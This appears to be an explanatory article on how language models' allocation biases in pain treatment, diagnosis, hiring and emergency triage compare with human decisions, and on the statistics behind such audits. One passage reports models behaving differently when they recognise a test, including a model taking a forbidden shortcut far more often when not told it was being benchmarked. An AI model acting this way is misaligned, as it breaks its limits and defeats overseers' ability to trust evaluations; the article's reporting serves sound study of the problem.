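# How language models and people compare when they decide who gets care, a job or rescue

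## What it takes to compare a model's bias with a human one

Doctors, nurses, employers and members of the public often decide who gets something scarce or valuable, such as a treatment, a job interview or a donor organ. Allocation bias occurs when who gets it varies with a trait such as race, sex, age or species while the rest of the case stays the same. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge the same written cases as people, so researchers can check whether both favour the same recipients.

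A vignette is a short written case, and two versions that differ only in the trait under test form a counterfactual pair. In a published study, clinicians given a heart case in two versions, one about a Black man and one about a White man, suggested coronary artery disease for both. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* reports that ChatGPT-4 and Bard did the same when researchers entered the case in May 2023. For women, one chatbot suggested the disease for a White woman but not for a Black woman, while the other suggested it for both.

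Chatbots are trained in two stages. First, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of human writing. This produces a base model, which continues any passage with text that is likely given that collection. In post-training, developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding the answers that human raters or automated graders prefer. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that such rewards can teach a model to agree and to give socially desirable answers. A bias may therefore come from the original text or from post-training. To separate the two, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave the same hiring decisions to base models and their post-trained versions.

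### Gaps and odds

The simplest measure of allocation bias is the gap, which is the rate of favourable decisions for one group minus the rate for another, in percentage points. In an invented example, people approve 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, and three models judge the same applicants.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Odds ratio | Effect on the human bias |
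|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | +10 | 1.5 | |
| Model 1 | 65% | 45% | +20 | 2.3 | amplifies |
| Model 2 | 55% | 52% | +3 | 1.1 | reduces |
| Model 3 | 50% | 55% | −5 | 0.8 | inverts |

A model amplifies the human bias when its gap has the same sign as the human gap and is further from zero, reduces it when its gap has the same sign and is closer to zero, and inverts it when its gap has the opposite sign. If the human gap is +10, in favor of group A, a model gap of −5 is an inversion even though it is closer to zero, because it favors group B. An inverted gap can also be larger than the human one, so a model at −25 would treat group A worse than people treat group B.

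A gap in percentage points can mislead when overall approval rates differ. Approving 10% of group A and 5% of group B gives a gap of 5 points, and so does approving 90% and 85%. But members of group A are twice as likely as members of group B to be approved at the low rates, and only 6% more likely at the high rates. The odds ratio reflects this difference. Odds are approvals divided by refusals, so the ratio is about 2.1 at the low rates (10/90 against 5/95) and about 1.6 at the high rates (90/10 against 85/15).

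Whether a model looks more or less biased than people can depend on the measure. A lenient model that approves 98% of group A and 94% of group B has a gap of 4 points, so it looks less biased than people, whose gap is 10 points. But its odds ratio is about 3.1, twice the human 1.5, because it refuses members of group B three times as often as members of group A. Both measures are correct, but if a study reports only one of them and omits the approval rates, readers can't tell that the other would support the opposite conclusion.

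### Where the human numbers come from

The human baseline is a measurement of how people decide the same or closely matched cases. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with human abilities, sensibly recommends giving people and systems the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools. Bias studies use four kinds of baseline, each with its own weakness.

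**Recruiting a new human sample in the same study** comes closest to the standard, because the researchers control what everybody sees. The usual problem is that the sample is small, especially when it consists of specialists. For *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) recruited 50 US physicians, who watched a video of a patient with chest pain, either a White man or a Black woman, and made decisions before and after reading advice from GPT-4. If half the doctors saw each patient, the margin of error on a gap in a yes-or-no decision could reach 28 percentage points either way. The two patients also differed in both race and sex, so a gap between them would not show which trait mattered. Participants also know that they are in a study, and may decide more evenly there than at work.

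One way to compare a model with people is to re-use human results published years earlier. The chatbot study with the heart case re-used 19 vignettes from four medical specialties and the answers clinicians gave in the original studies. Re-use is inexpensive and provides answers from professionals whom few researchers could recruit again. But a difference between old human answers and new model answers may reflect the years in between, a change in medical practice or a slightly different question.

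**Field experiments on employers.** In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications and count the replies. The employers don't know they are being studied, so a gap in replies between groups reflects how they behave at work. These experiments match the model's task less closely, however. Wang and colleagues compared models with past experiments of this kind, but their models judged candidate profiles built from labour-market data, with race, sex and disability stated outright. An employer's reply is also only a first step towards a job. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that a minority of employers accounts for much of the discrimination, so a model that matches the human average may resemble few actual employers.

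Researchers can train a separate model to predict the decisions that staff at hospitals and firms have recorded. They then change the person's sex or race in a record and treat the model's new prediction as the human answer. This provides a human baseline for thousands of cases that no person ever judged in both versions. But the records may leave out things that influenced the decision. If a nurse reacted to how pale a patient looked and the file lists only age, sex and blood pressure, the model may attribute the effect of the paleness to sex. It may also miss a bias that was real but rare.

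### One model is not a crowd

People disagree about a vignette because they differ from one another, but a single model's answers to it usually vary by chance. The software picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even", found the model's answers highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature changes little if a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer. The study concludes that repeated runs vary around one fixed judgement, whereas people vary in their actual interpretations. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) recounts an extreme case in which GPT-3.5 gave the same answer every time, so the researchers could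 not calculate an effect size.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares how people and models answer when asked whether a man and a woman are equally likely to be a doctor or the man is more likely. In a 2019 study, 93% of 199 people chose "equally likely". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered 210 times and chose it every time. The paper reports a highly significant difference between each model and the people, but its test counts 210 replies from one model as 210 respondents. The results do show that both models always gave the answer that most people gave. The significance level is much less informative, because another thousand replies from the same model would make the difference look more significant without testing any more models.

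*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. Researchers can avoid it by summarising each model's answers as one figure or by using statistical methods that allow for the clustering. Those methods need about 20 models or more for stable estimates. With only a few models, the paper recommends limiting conclusions to those models and generalising across many independent cases rather than across models.

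A model that always gives its likelier answer can amplify a human bias without having a stronger preference than people do. Suppose that 55% of people prefer to save the younger of two patients and a model picks the younger one every time. The gap is 10 percentage points for people (55 minus 45) and 100 for the model, ten times as large, but the model may favour the younger patient only slightly. To measure the strength of the preference, researchers have to trade age off against another factor, for instance by improving the older patient's chance of survival step by step until the choice switches. The distinction may not matter much to older patients, who would be passed over every time if a hospital followed the model.

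### Flips and noise

Other models do change their answers from run to run, which creates a different problem. Many audits report a flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the decision changes in either direction. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs. It approves only the version from group A in 15 pairs and only the version from group B in 5. The flip rate is 20% and the gap is +10 points (15 minus 5). If the flips had split 10 and 10, the flip rate would still be 20%, but the gap would be zero.

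Some of those flips would have happened anyway. The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when the identical prompt runs again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, who found floors from 2.5% to 23.7% in six models making clinical decisions, worked out how the floor and the flip rate relate. If a model approves a case with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. If the model approves the group A version with probability *p* and the group B version with probability *q*, then

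expected flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = average of the two noise floors + (*p* − *q*)².

For the human rates in the table, 0.6 and 0.5, the two floors are 48% and 50%, which average 49%. The squared difference between the rates is 0.01, so the expected flip rate is 50%. A real gap of 10 points therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor. An auditor who declared the model fair because the two figures were so close would miss the whole gap.

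The remedy is a signed test, such as McNemar's, which takes only the pairs that flipped and checks whether they flipped mostly in one direction. With no bias, 20 flipped pairs would split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time. Even this test can miss a model that favours group A in some cases and group B in others, because the two effects cancel. Results for a single case are also hard to interpret when a study records only one answer per version. In the heart case, the researchers saved only the first response to each version, so the different answers for the White and the Black woman could come from race or from chance.

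Re-running an identical prompt also doesn't test whether its wording affects the answer. A model with a noise floor of zero gives the same answer on every run, but it may still give a different one when the prompt is reworded. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier work had reported in GPT models.

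### Familiar cases and recognisable tests

Published vignettes are convenient because they come with human answers, but they may be in the text a model was trained on, and the model may then repeat an answer from that text. To avoid this, *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used new vignettes written by clinicians. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used six unpublished cases alongside 50 that had been public since 2021. They argue that exposure to the public cases affects every version equally, because the audit itself inserts the patient's race and sex. This protects the comparison between patients fairly well, but less so if the training text also included articles explaining that the vignettes test for racial bias. New vignettes avoid the problem, but nobody has yet collected human answers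 to them.

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen. Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model looked for this in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, against 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say in which direction the choices moved, or how far. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect in one situation, with a small experiment that added a line telling the model its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government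 body that tests models before release, reports more broadly in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

None of this evidence concerns allocation bias directly. But two patients who are identical except for race are easy to recognise as a test, and a model that behaves better when tested would show a smaller gap in that test than in a hospital. Young and Matthews suspected that an explicit racial label might prompt a guarded answer, so in some versions they gave only a name. People can also guess the purpose of a study, which is one reason field experiments remain valuable despite their looser match.

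### Matching people is not the same as being fair

A human baseline records what people do, and people may be treating patients badly. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A model that prescribed at exactly those rates would match the human baseline and reproduce the disparity. The baseline also does not show which rate is right. Doctors may have given women too few opioids or men too many. A model that prescribed opioids to 20% of each group would have no gap but might leave many women and men in pain.

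Some differences between groups are medically justified, because a patient's sex or age can change the likely diagnosis or the safe dose. Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance the combinations of trait and decision for which a difference would be clinically defensible, and exclude those combinations from any claim of bias.

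## Diagnosis and pain treatment of patients who differ only in race or sex

The heart case appears in Kim and colleagues' *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, an early comparison of chatbots with clinicians. Kim and colleagues copied the study's 19 vignettes word for word from experiments on bias in doctors, which were designed so that the patient's gender, race or social position should not affect the right care. They label ChatGPT-4 and Bard as chatbot 1 and chatbot 2 without saying which is which. The results for three of the vignettes follow.

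| Case | Clinicians | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack: give a clot-dissolving drug? | Black men 52%, White men 48% (as published) | Yes for the White man only; uncertain for the Black and Hispanic women; no for the others | Unable to assess any patient |
| Is it lupus? | White men 78%, Black men 84%, White women 86%, Black women 89% | Yes for all four | Yes for both men; rheumatoid arthritis for the White woman; no assessment for the Black woman |
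| Severe acne: isotretinoin first? | Men 43%, women about 25%, transgender men 37%, transgender women 34% | Yes for the man only | Yes for the man and the transgender man |

Neither the chatbot results nor the human results can support the conclusion that chatbot 1 is racially biased and reverses a slight human preference for treating Black men, although the first row looks that way.

The clinicians' figures are probably not approval rates. They appear to come from a 2007 experiment by Alexander Green and colleagues, which included 220 doctors according to Medical Xpress' *Emergency treatment may be only skin deep* (2007). Kim and colleagues' figures for another question about the heart patient show that 108 doctors saw a Black man and 112 saw a White man, so their paper can't be right that 114 doctors recommended the drug for the Black man. The published counts, 114 and 106, add up to 220,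 which suggests that somebody divided one total between the two patients. Even if 52% and 48% were the true rates, the margin of error on the gap would be about 13 percentage points.

*The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations* (Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt, 2021), a review of vignette experiments, reports that in the study by Green's team, doctors with a stronger unconscious preference for White people were more likely to treat White patients and to leave Black patients untreated. An average across all the doctors would also hide this pattern, because doctors with opposite leanings can cancel each other out.

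Each chatbot has only one saved answer per patient. If chatbot 1 recommended the drug half the time, whoever the patient was, it would approve the White man and refuse the Black man in a quarter of such tests. Even if a more consistent model had no bias and its answers differed by chance in only 10% of pairs, a test of 19 pairs would produce at least one mismatch 86% of the time. Asking about each patient a few times would have helped a great deal. Four approvals out of four for the White man and none out of four for the Black man would be significant at about the 3% level, but no result can be significant with one answer each. Kim and colleagues saw several drafts of each answer from chatbot 2 and noticed little difference between them, but they report nothing similar for chatbot 1.

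The acne case is more suggestive, because both chatbots put isotretinoin first for the man but not for the woman, and clinicians also chose it more often for the man. Isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so some caution with patients who could become pregnant is reasonable. The size of the gap among clinicians is also uncertain. The paper reports that 67 clinicians chose the drug for the woman, which it gives as 25% in one place and 24% in another. The other three patients each had about 190 clinicians, and in a group of that size 67 would be 35%. The gap between the man and the woman would then be 8 points instead of 18. The chatbots' answers also aren't quite comparable with the clinicians' choices, since the "list of options" they gave the woman may have included isotretinoin further down.

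### Doctors who took advice from GPT-4

A model's bias could matter most through its effect on the doctors who consult it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), the published version of their chest-pain experiment, Goh, Bunning and colleagues tested how consulting GPT-4 affects doctors' decisions. Of the 50 doctors, 25 watched the White man and 25 watched the Black woman read the same script about feeling tired and short of breath after a walk. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they consulted GPT-4 and could revise their choice.

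| | White man | Black woman | Gap (White man minus Black woman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 47% | 63% | −16 |
| Correct after advice | 65% | 80% | −15 |

Advice raised accuracy by 18 points for both patients. Much of the gain came from the question about what to do immediately. Only 12% of doctors initially chose the right answer (a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department), while 62% preferred a stress test within two or three days.

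The paper concludes that GPT-4 improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. This is a fair description of the doctors' decisions, although 25 doctors per patient is too few to detect a modest change in the gap between the two patients. The study provides much less evidence about bias in GPT-4 itself. For the first two questions, every doctor read the same answer, which the researchers had generated beforehand, so the model's advice could not differ between the patients. Doctors could ask GPT-4 their own questions only for the other two. The researchers also re-ran the case with and without the patient's race and sex until August 2023, and the recommendations stayed the same. By May 2024, a newer version sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department, so a doctor who asked then might have received worse advice.

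An earlier study with the same videos found bias in physicians' answers, but in this one the physicians did better for the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that bias among physicians is not consistent.

### How people judge pain

No blood test or scan can show how bad a patient's pain is, so a clinician's assumptions can affect treatment. Hospital records show large differences in treatment by race and sex. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of emergency patients with broken limbs in which 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients received a painkiller, although both groups reported similar pain. In the emergency study described earlier, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, 60% of women and 67% of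 men received any painkiller, and women waited longer.

Patients in medical records differ in many ways at once, so Hoffman and colleagues instead gave 222 White medical students and junior doctors two short cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other White, and each file stated the patient's race and gave a name that suggested it, such as Darnell or Connor. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. They then judged 11 false statements about biology, such as that Black people have thicker skin. About half thought at least one was possibly, probably or definitely true.

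Averaged over all trainees, race had no significant effect on the pain ratings, but its effect varied with how many of the false beliefs a trainee held. Trainees who held one standard deviation more of these beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, while those who held one standard deviation fewer rated it about half a point higher. Trainees with many false beliefs were also 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right drug for the Black patient, but those with few treated both patients about equally well. The researchers counted an opioid or similar drug as right because eight or nine of ten experienced physicians, depending on the case, had chosen one.

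Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain* that White and Black Americans, including nurses, assume that Black people feel less pain. They attributed this assumption to beliefs about status and hardship. But the review *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* reports a 2008 experiment in which the patient's race alone had no significant effect on 382 physicians' decisions about pain treatment.

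This makes it harder to choose a human baseline. A model with no racial gap in a pain vignette is less biased than the clinicians whose decisions appear in hospital records, but it is about the same as the trainees who read Hoffman's cases, because their average gap was also close to zero.

### The same cases given to GPT-4 and Gemini

Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, compared models with trainees directly by giving Hoffman's cases to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. To imitate the human sample, they told the models to answer as a particular trainee, with that person's age, sex and year of training, and ran the prompts 25 times. Neither the models nor the trainees rated pain significantly differently by the patient's race. The median pain rating was 6 for Gemini, 7 for GPT-4 and 8 for the trainees.

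Gemini endorsed 24% of the false statements, GPT-4 9% and the trainees 12%. In the combined data, respondents who endorsed more false statements were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating. Deb and Rodman report that this link did not differ between people and models, but their test had little chance of detecting a difference. One estimate comparing GPT-4 with the trainees had a confidence interval from 0.00 to about 1,300, where 1 means no difference. The models were also playing trainees, so their answers may be predictions of what a medical student would believe.

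The average result is more reliable, and the 2024 models matched the trainees on average. However, the trainees' average came from people who leaned in opposite directions. If a hospital replaced many doctors with one model, it would lose that variety, and every patient's treatment would depend on which way that model leaned.

### Stated race against names alone

In the largest audit of models on pain, Young and Matthews test their suspicion that an explicit label hides a bias that a name alone would reveal. They collected the responses for the larger of its two studies in November 2026.

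Their Study 1 used four models that anyone can download and run, made by Google, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta. Each model judged six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, which gives eight versions of each case. In the label condition, the file might begin with "a 38-year-old Black woman". In the name condition, it gave only a name and an age, with two names for each group. The model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.

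In a pilot, when the case included the patient's own pain rating, two of the models copied that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. A copied number can't reveal a bias, so Young and Matthews replaced the patient's rating with a description of how the patient behaved, such as pacing the room or guarding a leg.

After correction for the number of comparisons, no patient's ratings differed significantly from the White man's in either condition. Google's Gemma 3 came closest to showing a pattern, rating all seven other groups slightly higher when only names indicated race and sex. Each group had two names, and the difference came from one of the White men, Greg Baker. His average rating was 7.67, the lowest of the 16 names, while Todd Walsh's was 7.77, within the range of the other groups. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the audit would have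 suggested a small bias in favour of every other group.

### The 50 Q-Pain cases

Study 2 extended the test to 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model at one setting, such as with or without reasoning before the answer. The commercial models were smaller ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seventeen of the configurations also judged 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set that a clinician wrote to test models for bias in pain treatment. The set covers cancer pain, chronic and acute pain, and pain after surgery. In each case, the model decides whether to offer an opioid and, if so, whether the dose should be low or high.

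Q-Pain found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender in 2021, when it tested the base models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews found almost no such differences in the newer models. They made 1,386 comparisons with the White man, across both sets of cases, both conditions and every outcome. Taken individually, 25 of these passed the usual 5% threshold. If all the comparisons had been independent and no bias existed, chance would have produced up to about 69. None of the 25 survived a correction that limits the share of false alarms among reported findings.

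A more lenient correction, which allows only for the seven comparisons within each configuration, condition and outcome, leaves six significant differences. The Q-Pain results contain 102 such groups of seven, so chance alone could produce false positives in about five groups, and the six differences fall into five. But all six favour Black patients over the White man, and all appeared when the case stated race outright. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered an opioid to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to the White man. The other four were differences in rated pain of 0.15 to 0.17 points.

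Most of the panel showed the same tilt, though very faintly. When race was stated, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', by a median of 0.03 points on the ten-point scale. When only names signaled race, 12 of the 17 did so, by a median of 0.02 points. Young and Matthews suggest that post-training may have taught models to take particular care when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this. A difference of 0.03 points has no clinical importance, but it does suggest that stating race can slightly affect an answer, so an audit that relies on labels alone may measure a model's reaction to the label.

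### Why the opioid results do not show equal treatment

A statistically insignificant difference can mean that the model treats patients alike or that the study was too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test distinguishes between the two. The researchers choose a margin and count two patients as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction.

For pain ratings the margin was one point, half the change that patients consider important. All 574 differences passed. On Q-Pain, 237 of 238 would have passed with a margin of a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that the models rated pain the same for every group, but the result for Meta's smallest model carries little information because in Study 1 it gave each case one fixed rating whoever the patient was.

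For opioids, none of the four models in Study 1 passed the equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points, and the data could not exclude differences of about 20 points. That is larger than the human gaps of 11 points between women and men and 17 points between Black and White patients with broken limbs. The estimates are imprecise because the study had only six cases. Asking a model about the same kidney stone five times shows little about how it treats other conditions. If a model withheld strong opioids from Black women in one of the six cases, its average gap would move by 17 points. Study 1 therefore supports only a finding of "no detected difference" for opioids.

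The 50 Q-Pain cases narrow the range considerably, as the number of comparisons that passed at each margin shows.

| Outcome on Q-Pain | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Margin that covers every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid offered | 229 of 238 | 170 of 238 | 16.3 points |
| High dose recommended | 222 of 238 | 118 of 238 | 15.7 points |

On these cases, most of the models are unlikely to show a gap as large as the one between women and men in the emergency department. A five-point gap is often still possible, and it would affect many people if a large hospital system used the model.

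The Q-Pain cases also make some biases hard to detect. The reference answer in all 50 cases is to offer the opioid at the low dose, so the cases can't show whether a model is more likely to refuse one group when refusal is correct. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the drug to the White man at least 95% of the time. A model that offers the drug to nearly every patient makes few borderline decisions in which a preference could show.

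### How often the models changed their own answers

To measure the noise floor, Young and Matthews ran each prompt several times with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing, so a new seed gives a fresh draw from the same model. They counted how often two runs of an identical prompt led to different decisions, then how often the decision differed between the White man and another patient. For strong opioids in Study 1, with race and sex stated, they found:

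| Model | Same patient, new seed (noise floor) | Different patient, new seed | Different patient, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

The first two columns of figures can be compared directly. Changing the patient's race or sex altered the decision only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points more often than asking again about the same patient. The low figures in the last column can't be fairly compared with the floor, because using the same seed removes much of the randomness that the floor measures.

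Even an excess this small could come from a fairly large bias. By the formula for the expected flip rate, differences of about 12 points per case would produce Gemma's excess of 1.4 points. Those differences could also go in opposite directions across cases and cancel out, or the excess could be due to chance. On Q-Pain the median excess was 0.5 points, which corresponds to differences of about 7 points per case. Flip rates alone therefore can't show whether the models consistently favoured one group. Most of the evidence that they did not comes from the signed comparisons with the White man.

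The floor also varied widely with the model and the decision. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer about whether to offer an opioid every time a Q-Pain case was repeated, while Ministral changed its answer in up to 18% of repeats. GLM-4.6, with reasoning on, changed the dose in as many as 24%. Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose method Young and Matthews adopted, had found a similar range within one clinical system, from 2.2% for intensive care transfers to 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. A floor measured on one decision therefore can't be used for another, and opioid prescribing is among the noisier decisions.

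### The choice of model mattered more than the patient

Across the 17 configurations, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same White man ranged from 6% for Gemma 3, running on a local computer, to 93% for Meta's Llama 3.2. The middle nine configurations ranged from 24% to 46%. Within any single configuration, the largest difference between another patient's rate and the White man's was just under 10 percentage points.

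The way a model was run also affected how often it recommended the high dose. When Young and Matthews used a less compressed copy of the same Gemma model through a commercial service, it recommended the high dose in 31% of answers instead of 6%, though its pain ratings were almost identical. The serving software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B chose the high dose 16 to 19 percentage points less often when it reasoned for longer.

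For an individual patient, the hospital's choice of software could therefore matter more than race or sex. This arbitrariness is not an allocation bias, since it affects everyone who uses the same hospital, but it could become one if hospitals that serve different communities bought different models. It also makes an audit of one configuration weak evidence about another, even when the underlying model is the same. Repeating an audit need not be expensive, as the commercial services charged Young and Matthews $14.68 in total.

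No doctors took part in the audit. Its human baseline consists of hospital records and experiments on other cases, and the Q-Pain reference answers come from one clinical expert who was not being tested for bias. So the audit cannot establish that models have reduced or reversed the bias doctors would show on these 50 cases. Doctors might show no bias either, just as Hoffman's trainees showed none on average. Clinicians in a real emergency department also hear how patients speak, see how they are insured and work under time pressure, and a short typed case leaves this out.

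### Diagnoses that change with the patient's sex

A 2026 study, *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, seems to point the other way. It reports that models often produce different diagnoses for a man and a woman with identical findings. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model on 50 cases in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis.

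Researchers gave four models cases that did not mention the patient's sex and told them to guess it. GPT-4o mini answered "female" in 70% of cases and Gemini in about 36%. All four models labelled every psychiatric patient female and every heart patient male. Depression is only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so the models exaggerated a real difference. When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, and the other models did in 58% to 84% of cases. The guesses reveal associations that the models have learned, but the guesses themselves do not affect anyone's care.

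In the main test, each model listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of every case. The researchers combined ten repeats into one list per version. At a medium level of randomness, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

These figures look far worse than the pain results partly because they use a looser measure. Two lists count as a mismatch even if only the fifth diagnosis differs, and the lists typically shared about four of their five diagnoses. A mismatch, like a flip, doesn't show which patient fared worse, so these figures don't show that women lost a serious diagnosis more often than men. It is also not known how often two lists from doctors would differ.

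The larger problem is that the researchers never compared two lists for the same sex, so their results don't show how many mismatches chance alone would produce. Chance clearly contributes, because mismatches became more common as they increased the randomness of the models' answers, from 62% to 90% for GPT-4o mini. They attribute the differences that remain at low randomness to sex bias built into the models. Some may well be due to bias, since the models strongly associated certain specialties with one sex, and swapping a patient's sex also changes many of the triage scores that models assign. But the ten repeats per version are enough to check. Splitting the ten answers for the male patient into two sets of five and comparing the resulting lists would show roughly how many mismatches arise when the patient's sex stays the same.

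## Emergency triage by nurses and by models

Bias can also affect how long a patient waits for a doctor. In an emergency department, a nurse triages arriving patients by asking why they have come, measuring vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and giving each patient an urgency score. Most US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Level 1 patients need an immediate life-saving intervention. Level 2 patients are at high risk, confused or in severe pain. Everyone else is stable, and their level depends on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the nurse expects them to need: at least two for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

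Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent score than their condition warrants. A woman with a heart attack who gets level 3 instead of level 2 may sit in the waiting room while the damage to her heart grows. Over-triage takes staff and beds away from other patients, but hospitals accept some of it as a safety margin. The right score is often hard to determine, because nurses see things the record leaves out and experts disagree. Studies of structured triage report agreement between experts of 0.61 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

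### Training a model to score like the nurses

In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues trained language models to imitate nurses' scores and then changed the patient's sex in the triage notes, an idea borrowed from tests of hiring discrimination. They developed the method further in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), using records from Bordeaux University Hospital.

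1. From the adult admissions of 2016 to 2021, the researchers removed cases that would make no sense for the other sex, such as pregnancy. They also removed level 1 cases, because those patients often bypass formal triage. This left 144,888 admissions.
2. They trained Mistral NeMo, a general-purpose model, on half of these. It learned to predict the nurse's score from the notes, the vital signs and details such as the patient's age and the nurse's sex and experience.
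3. A second model rewrote every record in the other half, changing the patient's sex in the data field and in the wording of the notes but leaving the medical facts alone. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 500 rewritten records and classed none as failed.
4. The researchers compared the trained model's score for each original with its score for the rewritten version.

The trained model's agreement with the nurses was 0.72 on records it had not seen, which is within the range for human experts. Changing the patient's sex changed the model's score in 8.4% of cases.

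| | Score became less urgent | Score became more urgent | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's record rewritten as a woman's | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points less urgent |
| Woman's record rewritten as a man's | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.8 points more urgent |

Across all the pairs, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent score (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). An earlier version of the study reported about 2.1%, which is the sum of the two shifts. Both shifts measure the same difference between women and men, so adding them counts it twice.

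The effect is small, with the average score moving by about a hundredth of a level. Guerra-Adames and colleagues calculate that a 1.1-point shift across all French emergency departments would mean some 110,000 extra less-urgent scores for women each year, but they warn that this is not a count of harmed patients. The effect was largest at level 3, where it is not obvious whether the patient is in danger.

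In a repeat of the analysis with 76,432 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the female version was 2.2 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent score (1.7 to 2.7).

The Bordeaux records also include the nurse's sex, and almost all of the shift came from patients scored by female nurses. Among these patients, rewriting a man's record as a woman's made the score less urgent by a net 1.6 points, and rewriting a woman's as a man's made it more urgent by 1.0. Among patients of male nurses, both shifts were close to zero. Guerra-Adames and colleagues suggest that the bias may be stronger when nurse and patient have the same sex, but this doesn't fit their figures, because the largest shift was for male patients of female nurses. Male nurses scored about 15,000 of the patients in this analysis, so chance is unlikely to explain the contrast if admissions are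 independent. However, each nurse scores many patients, so the habits of a few nurses could account for it.

### How much of the shift comes from the nurses

Mistral NeMo was trained on a vast amount of general text before being trained on hospital records. If that text associates women with milder illness, the model may score women as less urgent even where the nurses did not. To test this, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch on only the Bordeaux records. Its results correspond to a shift of roughly 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for Mistral NeMo.

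Most of the shift therefore probably comes from the hospital's data, but about a third of it could come from what Mistral NeMo had learned earlier. The exact share is uncertain because the smaller model's estimate is imprecise and because that model predicted the nurses' scores less accurately (0.63 against 0.72), which could weaken any pattern it learned from them.

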